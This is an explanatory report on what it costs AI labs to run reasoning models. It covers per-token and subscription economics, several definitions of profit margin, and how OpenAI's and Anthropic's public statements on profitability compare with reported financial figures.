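# What AI lab leaders have said about inference costs and the profitability of reasoning models

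## What it costs to run a reasoning model, and four meanings of "profitable"

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, and they pay for computing each time someone uses one. Most of their newer products are reasoning models, which use more computing for each answer than earlier models did. People inside and outside the companies disagree about whether these costs make a lab lose more money as usage grows. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both discussed this publicly, with different kinds of profit in mind.

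### Training, inference and tokens

A company first trains a model by running a very large computation over text and other data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The cost of training a given model is the same however many people use it, but the cost of inference grows with every request.

AI companies count text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens and usually charge more for output (the text the model generates) than for input (the text the user sends).

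A reasoning model generates tokens to work through a problem before it gives its final answer, though the user often sees few or none of them. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Since then, the best score on the institute's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best score among models without reasoning. That improvement gives companies a good reason to sell reasoning models despite the extra computing they require.

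Suppose, for illustration, that serving a model costs its owner $5 per million output tokens, not counting the cost of processing the user's input. A 500-token answer then costs $0.0025. If the model generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning before the same answer, the company pays for 20,500 tokens, or $0.1025. That is 41 times as much, though the user sees an answer of the same length.

Reasoning makes up about 98% of the cost in that example, and real models can come close. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) priced reasoning tokens at the providers' published output rates and found that they made up a median 94.7% of the bill across its reasoning runs. Those runs used test questions, many of them in mathematics, code and science. Everyday requests probably need less reasoning, but they still need some. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*,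 reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average for questions as simple as the capital of Australia.

Many models also let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. Raising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from medium effort to its highest setting increased its average output from 4,692 to 13,271 tokens a question and its accuracy from 86% to 90%. The cost of the whole run rose from $28.20 to $79.60, or from about 14 cents a question to about 40. More effort doesn't always improve accuracy. Wani and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 percentage points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions at maximum effort than at high effort.

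### Falling prices and longer answers

The cost of an answer is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Over the past few years, the cost per token has mostly fallen while the number of tokens per answer has mostly risen.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI tracked the price customers paid per token for models that could match an earlier model's test score. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat its score on PhD-level science questions at $0.12 per million. Epoch AI estimated that the price of that level of performance fell 40-fold a year, and that the yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold across all the levels it studied. It warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

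Those figures compare prices per token, so they don't account for the fact that a newer model may use many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the price of running an entire test, including every reasoning token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, which is much slower than the steepest reported declines in token prices.

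Meanwhile, answers have grown longer. Du and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that reasoning models' outputs on test questions grow about fivefold a year. Growth has been slower in real use. *State of AI* (2026) covers 100 trillion tokens of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Output tokens per request almost tripled, mostly because of reasoning. Input and output together rose from under 2,000 tokens per request in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, and programming accounted for much of the increase.

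The rise is not universal. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) draws on a year of requests to one service, over which the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred. The median is a poor guide to the total bill, however, because a few very long answers can account for most of the spending even as the typical answer gets shorter, and output lengths in that record did become more varied towards the end. Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. In Du and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens a question and its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481, with accuracy almost unchanged (84.5% and 83%). The price of the run fell from $142.90 to $37.40.

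For frontier models, the best available at a given time, longer reasoning and larger model size have outweighed the savings from falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running the record-holding model on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The range is rough because only five to seven models held the record on each test in their data. In their example of how this can happen while prices fall, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the best score costs 10 times as much.

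People disagree about how long the burden lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models largely by letting them make use of longer outputs, so someone has to pay for the improvement again at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any particular achievement soon drops. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell to about a third over eight months. At the fastest rate of decline Epoch AI considers plausible, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

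Both arguments can hold because they concern different customers. Someone who wants the same task done next year will pay less for it, while someone who always wants the newest model and gives it harder work each time may well pay more. A lab's inference bill depends on how many of its customers are in the second group, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that many are. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than computing costs fall, so that total spending keeps climbing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in late 2026 that OpenAI's own researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents (models that work through long programming tasks in many steps) every month, measured at the prices customers pay. These researchers are not typical users, but their habits may show how other heavy users will behave.

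Most of these figures are prices, and a lab's profit depends on the gap between its prices and its costs. Competition may explain part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score on competition mathematics problems fell about 11.7-fold a year among the best-value models of all kinds, but 4.7-fold among open-weight models. Anyone can download and serve open-weight models, so they tend to sell close to cost. The researchers attribute the difference to shrinking margins at companies that keep their models closed, although the error ranges of the two estimates overlap. To the extent that they are right, labs have lost revenue per answer without a matching fall in costs.

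Prices can also be far above costs. Wani and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo ran six open-weight models on their own hardware and found it 2 to 26 times cheaper than paying cloud prices. For one large Qwen model, the cloud price was $3.60 per million tokens and their cost was $0.14. The comparison assumes machines that stay busy for five years, and Lenovo has an interest in selling such machines. It doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic pays, but it is a reason not to infer a lab's costs from its prices.

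### Payment per token and flat subscriptions

Whether long answers hurt a lab depends largely on how the customer pays. Software developers usually pay per token. Suppose the invented company above charges $15 per million tokens, which cost it $5 to serve. It makes a profit of half a cent on the 500-token answer and 20.5 cents on the answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Its margin is two-thirds in both cases, but the longer answer brings in 41 times the profit. If the price were below $5, the loss on the longer answer would likewise be 41 times as large.

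A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses it. At $20 a month, the company could serve 8,000 of the short answers before its computing cost exceeded the fee, but only 195 of the long ones, or six to seven a day. A $200 plan would cover about 1,950 long answers, or 65 a day. Either plan makes money only if it has enough light users to offset the heavy ones. Unlimited plans tend to attract heavy users, and Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it much more than expected, according to Investing.com's *Sam Altman says OpenAI ‘losing money’ on pro subscriptions* (2025).

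Free users bring in no subscription revenue, and each answer they receive adds to the company's costs. A company can accept this in the hope that some users will later pay, or that advertisers will. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) treats current prices in general as a subsidy that investors will not fund forever. It concludes that customers' total spending has to rise for the labs to become profitable, even as the cost of computing falls.

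### Four measures of profit

Another invented company has yearly revenue of 100. It spends 30 on computing for paying customers, 15 on computing for free users, 50 on computing for training and research, and 25 on staff and everything else. Its costs total 120. Whether it counts as profitable depends on which of these costs one subtracts from revenue.

| Item | Amount | Left from revenue of 100 | Measure |
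|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying customers | 30 | 70 | Inference margin: 70% |
| Computing for free users | 15 | 55 | |
| Computing for training and research | 50 | 5 | Compute margin: 5% |
| Staff and everything else | 25 | −20 | Operating margin: −20% |

The inference margin is the share of revenue left after the computing cost of serving paying customers. Press reports often call a similar figure the gross margin, but definitions of that term vary. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) also includes the cost of computing for free users, which would give the invented company a gross margin of 55% instead of 70%.

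The compute margin is the revenue left after all computing costs, including training, research and serving free users. A lab can have a high inference margin and almost no compute margin, as here, if it spends most of its customer revenue on building the next model.

The operating margin also subtracts staff, offices, marketing and the other costs of running the business. Companies sometimes publish an adjusted version that leaves out certain items, most often pay in shares. If 10 of the 25 in the last row were share pay, the adjusted operating margin would be −10%. Share pay can be a large expense at AI companies, and Epoch AI includes it in its breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers.

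Per-model accounting treats each model as a separate company and compares its training cost with the revenue it later earns. Amodei used this method in 2025 when he described each model as profitable.

Whether a real company counts as profitable also depends on the measure. Sevilla and colleagues used press reports to estimate the finances of all OpenAI's products during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. They found that OpenAI had a positive gross margin and roughly broke even after staff, marketing and administration costs, but that its gross profit was less than it spent on research and development.

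A company with an operating loss does not necessarily lose more with each additional request. Suppose the invented company's customers pay per token and double their use, while its other costs stay the same. Revenue rises to 200 and the serving cost to 60, so the loss of 20 becomes a profit of 50. If the same customers have flat subscriptions instead, the serving cost still doubles but revenue stays at 100. The inference margin drops from 70% to 40%, and the loss grows from 20 to 50.

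## Altman on subscriptions and the cost of serving users, and OpenAI's reported losses

On 5 January 2025, Altman posted on X: "insane thing: we are currently losing money on openai pro subscriptions!" He explained that "people use it much more than we expected", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*. When a follower asked whether OpenAI had planned the loss to make the service look good, Altman replied, "No, I personally chose the price and thought we would make some money", according to ITPro's *'People use it much more than we expected'*.

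Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek that OpenAI had also priced its cheaper plan without a rigorous study. The company tested $20 and $42 a month, heard that $42 was a little too much, and picked $20.

OpenAI had launched the Pro plan in December 2024 at $200 a month. It offered practically unlimited use of o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, and of o1 pro mode, which used more computing on each question. It also included the video generator Sora, advanced voice tools and faster processing. Altman's remark was about the whole plan, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from reasoning models. He attributed the loss to how much subscribers used the plan, not to the cost of each request, and he didn't say how large the loss was or which costs he was counting.

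### Why a flat plan can lose money

Reasoning can still turn a profitable plan into a losing one. In the earlier illustration, an answer with long reasoning costs $0.1025, so a $200 monthly plan breaks even at about 65 answers a day. Suppose some subscribers ask 10 questions a day and others ask 200. A light user costs $30.75 a month, leaving $169.25 of the fee, while a heavy user costs $615, which is $415 more than the fee. The plan loses money if more than about 29% of subscribers are heavy users. If the same answers needed no reasoning, each would cost $0.0025, and even a heavy user would cost only $15 a month.

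The price of the plan makes that mix worse. Someone who asks ten questions a day can usually manage with the $20 plan, so most people who pay ten times as much have run into its limits. Once they have paid, extra questions are free, so they have no reason to choose a cheaper model or a shorter answer.

A usage cap limits how much one subscriber can cost. With a cap of 100 answers a day, the invented company could lose at most $107.50 a month on any subscriber. Raising the price helps less than it seems to, because light users are likely to leave first. Companies can also sell credits for use beyond the cap, so that heavier use brings in more revenue. In early 2025, Altman said OpenAI might consider usage-based pricing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

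In autumn 2026, OpenAI halved the number of tokens in its $200 plan and added a $500 plan, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The $500 plan allows only about 21% more use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model, than the $200 plan did before the cut, so heavy users have to pay two and a half times as much to keep roughly the volume they had.

### What a subscription buys at list prices

Subscribers see their usage on a meter that runs from 0 to 100%, not as a number of tokens. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in October 2026, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) sent repeated requests designed to use almost only one type of token, such as output, and recorded how far the meter moved. They used the results to convert each plan's allowance into tokens, then priced it at the rates developers pay per token.

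Parekh reported that $200 a month bought about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. The same fee bought about $2,485 worth of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 before the subscriber reached a separate cap on that model, with half the plan still unused. The gap was much wider for the companies' mid-priced models, where Anthropic's plans bought about five times as much Opus 5.5 as OpenAI's bought GPT-6.1 Sol. A plan's dollar value therefore depends on the model and the kind of work.

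These sums are calculated at list prices, which include whatever margin the lab earns, so they don't measure its losses. In June 2026, TechSpot nonetheless covered an earlier SemiAnalysis test as a sign that fees may not cover "the actual cost of heavy use". If the margin were two-thirds, as in the earlier illustration, $2,897 worth of tokens would cost about $966 to serve. OpenAI would then lose heavily on a subscriber who used the whole allowance and break even on one who used about 21% of it. To break even on the heaviest users, it would need a margin of about 93% at list prices. OpenAI therefore probably loses money on subscribers who exhaust their plans, but whether a plan loses money overall depends on how many do.

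During the same period, OpenAI lowered the list price of GPT-6.1 Sol but did not change the number of tokens in its plans. The cut reduced the dollar value of those plans without changing the cost of serving them.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of computing use is more informative about cost. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use more than 40% of its inference computing. On those rough numbers, the rest of Anthropic's business brings in about six times as much revenue per unit of computing as subscriptions do. They also say that subscriptions make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI, and that a subsidised plan can still make sense as marketing.

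### "Profitable on inference"

In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman and other executives, including the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, hosted an on-the-record dinner for ten reporters in San Francisco, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him making a much broader claim there: "We're profitable on inference." Without the cost of training, he said, OpenAI would be "a very profitable company". He added that OpenAI would always be training its next model, but could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it needed to.

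Even without training costs, OpenAI would have to cover staff, marketing and offices to make a profit, and Lightcap may have been less sure than Altman that it could. The hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* were at the dinner. According to the Hacker News commenter 827a, they described Altman turning to Lightcap for confirmation and Lightcap saying they were close. A forum summary of a podcast is weak evidence, but it matches the accounts that leaked later.

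The claim about inference is consistent with the January post, because OpenAI can lose money on one plan while making money on inference as a whole. Suppose Pro brings in $10 of every $100 in revenue and costs $12 to serve, while everything else brings in $90 and costs $38. Pro loses $2, but total revenue still exceeds the cost of inference by $50.

Altman was more cautious when he next discussed OpenAI's path to profit, on the *Big Technology Podcast* in December 2025. He said that inference would become a larger part of OpenAI's computing and that this "eventually subsumes the training expense". He also said that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so fast, and that people should worry if it ever has a lot of computing that it can't sell at a profit. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* transcribes the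 exchange.

By June 2026, Altman had told CNBC that companies' concern about what they spend on AI was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports. Customers' large per-token bills are revenue for OpenAI, so he was not admitting that OpenAI was losing money on the work. The risk for a lab is that these customers cut back or switch to cheaper models. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later told a Goldman Sachs conference that usage of a model called Luna rose tenfold after a price cut, according to Parekh. Tenfold usage raises revenue if the price falls by less than 90%, but it raises profit only if the new price still exceeds the cost of serving.

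### Whether OpenAI makes money on inference

OpenAI has not published its accounts, and it submitted its S-1 confidentially, according to Quartz (2026). The figures below therefore come from press reports of internal documents and from leaks.

The best support for Altman is a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised by Bergen (2025) in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*. According to the report, OpenAI kept 52% of its revenue after paying to run models for paying users at the end of 2024, and 70% in October 2025. The report calls this the "compute margin", but it is an inference margin because it excludes training and free users. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not released the figures and declined to comment further. If the figures are right, revenue from paying customers as a group already exceeded the cost of running models for them when Altman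 wrote that Pro was losing money.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the improvement to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier. That tier was presumably Pro, which could have raised the overall margin even while losing money. If a user costs $250 a month to serve, OpenAI loses $230 on the $20 plan but only $50 on the $200 plan.

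OpenAI's margin is much lower when free users are included. The Information reported that its gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a forecast of 46%. Inference costs quadrupled that year, partly because demand exceeded expectations and OpenAI had to buy expensive computing power at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that about $4.5 billion of inference spending went on paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. With revenue of about $13.1 billion, these figures give a margin of about 66% on paying users alone and 36% on all users, close to both reported margins.

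Most of those numbers trace back to one news outlet. They can be checked separately against figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified and the blogger Ed Zitron published in June 2026. OpenAI declined to comment on the figures. The table uses the figures from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and adds a line for the result before research and development.

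| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Result before research and development | −0.97 | −1.73 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | −8.78 | −20.92 |

The $8.4 billion estimate for inference is larger than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in 2025, so if the estimate is right, OpenAI must have recorded some inference elsewhere. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counts inference for free users as marketing. Marketing and cost of revenue together came to $13.23 billion, only slightly more than revenue, and some of the marketing budget certainly paid for actual marketing. OpenAI therefore very probably earned more than it spent on serving all its users, unless it recorded much of that spending under research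 and development.

An earlier leak seemed to show the opposite. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published in November 2025, reported that OpenAI had spent $3.77 billion on inference with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Leaked figures for Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue implied that OpenAI earned at least $4.33 billion over those nine months. At that minimum, inference would have cost twice as much as OpenAI earned. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Zitron wrote that he could not reconcile the documents with earlier reports.

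The revenue figure was a minimum and turned out to be far too low. The Decoder explains that Microsoft also pays part of its own AI revenue to OpenAI, so the leaked payments were probably what remained after subtracting that amount. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg had already reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that revenue was about $4.3 billion for the first six months alone.

The spending figure is harder to dismiss, but the audited accounts suggest that some of it was not for serving customers. OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft for the whole of 2025 were $17.2 billion, of which $10.59 billion was for research and development. That leaves about $6.6 billion for everything else, less than the $8.67 billion that the November leak gave for inference in just nine months. If both leaks are accurate, at least $2 billion of that inference was for research. Researchers do run models in large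 volumes, for instance to generate training data, and this counts as inference even though it doesn't serve customers.

### OpenAI without the cost of training

Altman's claim that OpenAI would be very profitable without training is less well supported. Even excluding all research and development, the company had an operating loss of $1.73 billion in 2025. This calculation favors Altman's claim because it excludes researchers' pay as well as training costs.

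Altman may have been leaving out stock pay. OpenAI awarded employees about $6 billion in stock in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues assume that 40% of such pay goes to running the products rather than research. Excluding that 40% would turn the loss into a profit of about $0.7 billion, or 5% of revenue. Leaving out Microsoft's share of revenue would also improve the result, but OpenAI would owe that money whether or not it trained new models.

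The result also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and other research. Epoch AI put inference spending that year at $1.8 billion, based on press reports. Excluding only the final runs would hardly change the 2024 operating loss of $8.78 billion, and excluding the full $5 billion would still leave a loss of about $3.8 billion.

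### Forecasts and losses in 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI did not forecast that spending on inference would overtake spending on training soon. The company planned to spend $32 billion on training that year, according to The Decoder, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. Together these come to about $46 billion, close to the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. Through 2030, training accounts for nearly $440 billion of a projected $665 billion for training and running models, or about two-thirds, much the same share as in 2026. That share is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark at the August dinner that most of what OpenAI was building was for inference. His plan to outgrow the cost of training therefore depends mostly on revenue, and OpenAI did not expect to generate cash until 2030.

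OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cites a person familiar with the figures. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes share-based pay, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report on documents about the quarter. Because revenue grew faster than the loss, the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. In dollar terms, adjusted costs rose more than revenue, by about $4.1 billion compared with $3.3 billion.

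Critics have used losses like these to dispute Altman's claim about inference. *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, also from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites a $12 billion loss in the third quarter of 2025 and finds nothing in the figures to suggest that OpenAI was profitable on inference. But a company-wide loss includes training and all other costs, so it can't by itself refute a claim about inference. OpenAI's adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $20.9 billion. The operating loss would have been the same whether serving users accounted for $3 billion of that, for a margin of 70%, or $12 billion, for a margin of −20%.

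## Amodei's claim that each model is profitable while the company loses money

Amodei defends AI companies' losses by comparing what a company spends on training a model with what that same model earns the following year, whereas Altman left the cost of training out of his calculation.

Amodei made this argument twice in the summer of 2025. In a Big Technology Podcast (2025) interview released on 30 July, host Alex Kantrowitz suggested that Anthropic would lose about $3 billion that year and asked when it would become profitable. Amodei replied that running the models was "already fairly profitable", that staff and buildings cost relatively little, and that the big expense was training the next model. A week later he repeated the argument on Cheeky Pint, an interview series hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison.

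### The example

In both interviews, Amodei gives the example of a company that trains a model in 2023 for $100 million, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. The company spends $1 billion that year on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. By then it is spending $10 billion on a third.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
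|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's loss grows every year, yet the first two models each earn twice what they cost to train. Amodei told Collison that each model would be profitable if it were a separate company. The lab loses money because it keeps training a much more expensive model while the previous one is still bringing in revenue.

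Amodei did not offer these numbers as Anthropic's, and he told Kantrowitz that they were "not exact or even close". When Collison suggested that models earned back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei answered, "I don't want to make any specific claims", and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model. The example shows how a company could lose money while each of its models was profitable, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's models were profitable.

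### What a model has to earn

Let T be the cost of training a model. The model brings in revenue of k times T, and m is the inference margin, so mkT remains after the cost of serving customers. The next model costs g times T to train. If the first model earns all its revenue while the company trains the second, then:

- the model's profit is mkT − T, or (mk − 1)T;
- the company's result for that year is mkT − gT, or (mk − g)T.

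The model's profit exceeds the company's by (g − 1)T, the increase in training spending from one model to the next. In Amodei's example, k is 2, g is 10, and m is 100% because he subtracted no inference costs. The model that cost $1 billion to train makes a profit of $1 billion, but training spending rises by $9 billion, so the company loses $8 billion.

Amodei acknowledged to Collison that there was "some cost to inference", but asked him to assume, in what he called a cartoonish example, that the model was still profitable. With k at 2, the model is profitable only if the inference margin is above 50%.

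Anthropic's reported margin was lower. The company said in December 2025 that it expected a gross margin of 40% for the year, according to The Information. At that margin, a model that cost $100 million to train and earned $200 million would cost $120 million to serve, for a loss of $20 million. Anthropic had earlier aimed for 50%, the margin at which this model would break even.

The reported margin for 2024 was −94%, so Anthropic spent $1.94 for every dollar of revenue. No model can earn back its training cost at a negative margin. If the figure is right, Anthropic's models as a group did not fit Amodei's description in 2024, though they may have come much closer in 2025.

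Margins can also change quickly. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic kept finding improvements that made its models about 50% more efficient to run. If that means 50% more output from the same computing, one such improvement would raise a 40% margin to 60% at unchanged prices. The $100 million model would then make $20 million instead of losing $20 million.

Kantrowitz also asked about flat subscriptions, on which Altman had admitted a loss. One developer had told Kantrowitz of getting $6,000 worth of use a month, at API prices, from a $200 Anthropic plan. Amodei said Anthropic had not fully understood how much people could use and had tightened its limits in the previous few days. But he insisted, "We are not, in fact losing money." If API prices included a 40% margin, serving that developer would have cost $3,600 a month. His denial is therefore plausible for subscribers as a group, or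 for inference as a whole, but hardly for the heaviest users.

### When training costs stop rising so fast

In February 2026, Amodei gave a version of the example that included inference, speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. The company is meanwhile spending $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion. Amodei again called the numbers stylised.

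This version is more favourable because the margin is 75% and revenue is four times the training cost (k = 4) instead of twice. When k is 4, a model breaks even at a margin of 25%, so Anthropic's reported 40% would be enough to make a profit. Whether Anthropic's models were profitable in 2025 therefore depends heavily on k, which Amodei has not given for any real model.

The table applies both examples to a model that costs $100 million and shows what happens as g falls. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

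| Assumptions | Model's profit | Company's result if g = 10 | If g = 3 | If g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, no inference cost | 100 | −800 | −100 | 100 |
| k = 2, m = 40% | −20 | −920 | −220 | −20 |
| k = 4, m = 75% | 200 | −700 | 0 | 200 |

When training costs stop rising, the company's profit or loss equals the model's. Slower growth in training costs therefore makes a company profitable only if its models already are. Amodei told Patel that computing was growing about threefold a year. If training costs grew at that rate, the company in his February example would break even.

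The table keeps k fixed, so revenue rises as fast as training costs. As a reason to expect this, Amodei told Collison that ten times the training might turn a model from the equivalent of a smart undergraduate into that of a smart PhD student, and that a pharmaceutical company might say the improvement was worth about ten times as much. But if ten times the training brought in only five times the revenue, k would halve with each model. If it fell from 2 to 1, the second model's revenue would only cover its training, and any cost of serving it would be a loss.

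According to the figures Amodei gave Patel, Anthropic's revenue did grow about tenfold a year for three years, from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. Without training costs for the same years, though, these figures can't show whether k held steady.

### Which costs belong to a model

A model's training cost can mean the cost of the final computation that produced it, or it can also include all the research that led up to it. The final computation can be surprisingly cheap. In early 2025, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that future models would be much bigger.

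More recent models have also used less computing than outsiders assumed. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The forum user backslashN (2026), summarizing the post in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and many used considerably less. The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

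As a rough estimate, suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If T covers only the final computation, most Claude models have probably repaid it many times over.

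But on that definition, growth no longer explains the company's losses. Suppose a lab releases four models a year. Each costs 25 for its final training run and earns 150 after inference costs, for a profit of 125. The lab also spends 900 a year on experiments, failed runs and researchers' pay. Every model is profitable, yet the lab loses 400 a year and would keep losing that much even if its training costs never rose again.

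The proportions in that example are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Amodei was probably counting more than the final training run, since he told Collison that each new model needed much more "upfront R&D investment". He and Collison also compared AI labs to drug companies, which must recover the cost of their failed drugs from the ones that succeed.

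Amodei told Kantrowitz that the cost of people and buildings was "not that large in the scheme of things", but at OpenAI, staff accounted for about $4.6 billion of an estimated $15 billion in research and development spending in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Most of the $4.6 billion was pay in shares, so Amodei's remark may be more accurate for cash spending than for total costs.

### GPT-5 as a test

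The GPT-5 estimates by Sevilla and colleagues are the closest outside test of Amodei's claim that each model is profitable. They cover all of OpenAI's products from 7 August to 11 December 2025, because nobody outside the company knows what a single model earns. Sevilla and colleagues chose OpenAI because more of its financial information was public.

They estimated revenue of $6 billion by interpolating between reported monthly figures. For inference, they took OpenAI's reported spending for the whole year and assigned this period a share proportional to its revenue, which came to about $4 billion, including inference for free users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion. They put the gross margin at about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%.

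Development costs were harder to assign. Sevilla and colleagues counted everything OpenAI spent on research and development between the release of its previous major reasoning model, o3, in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. They estimated this at about $5 billion, which is $3 billion more than the gross profit. In Amodei's terms, T is $5 billion, k is 1.2 and m is about a third, so GPT-5 earned back roughly 40% of its development cost.

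Excluding free users doesn't change the result. At the 70% margin reported for OpenAI's paying users in October 2025, the gross profit would have been $4.2 billion, still less than $5 billion. The result does depend on how T is defined. If final training runs took a tenth of research computing in 2025, as in 2024, they cost about $0.3 billion in those four months, and GPT-5's gross profit was almost seven times that.

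Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the four-month window is arbitrary. Counting the research on earlier reasoning models that GPT-5 benefited from would raise its cost, while some of the spending in the window will help later models. They also note that an unprofitable model can be a good investment if it attracts customers and helps the company raise money.

GPT-5's main problem was that OpenAI replaced it after four months. At about $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion, and even the nine-month payback that Collison suggested would have been too slow. Sevilla and colleagues blame competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

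The result improves somewhat over a longer period. When Sevilla and colleagues added the first three months of the next model, GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion. They thought the combined family might break even after another three months. Treating related models as one product is reasonable when they share much of their research, and it makes Amodei's claim more likely to hold.

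The study is weaker evidence about Anthropic. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be in a similar position because it reported similar gross margins, but they did not estimate what its models cost to develop or how long the models kept selling.

### Whether a lab can stop training

Amodei told Kantrowitz that a company that stopped investing in its next model would "probably" have a viable business with its existing ones. Kantrowitz objected that customers could switch to open-weight models once those caught up. Amodei called open source a red herring, because someone still has to pay for the computing to run open models, and because what matters is whether a competing model is better. But a lab that stopped training would eventually face better models, open or closed.

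Patel raised the same problem in February 2026, suggesting that a lab that only served its current models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Amodei had already made a similar point, telling Patel that such a lab would have no demand "because you'll fall behind".

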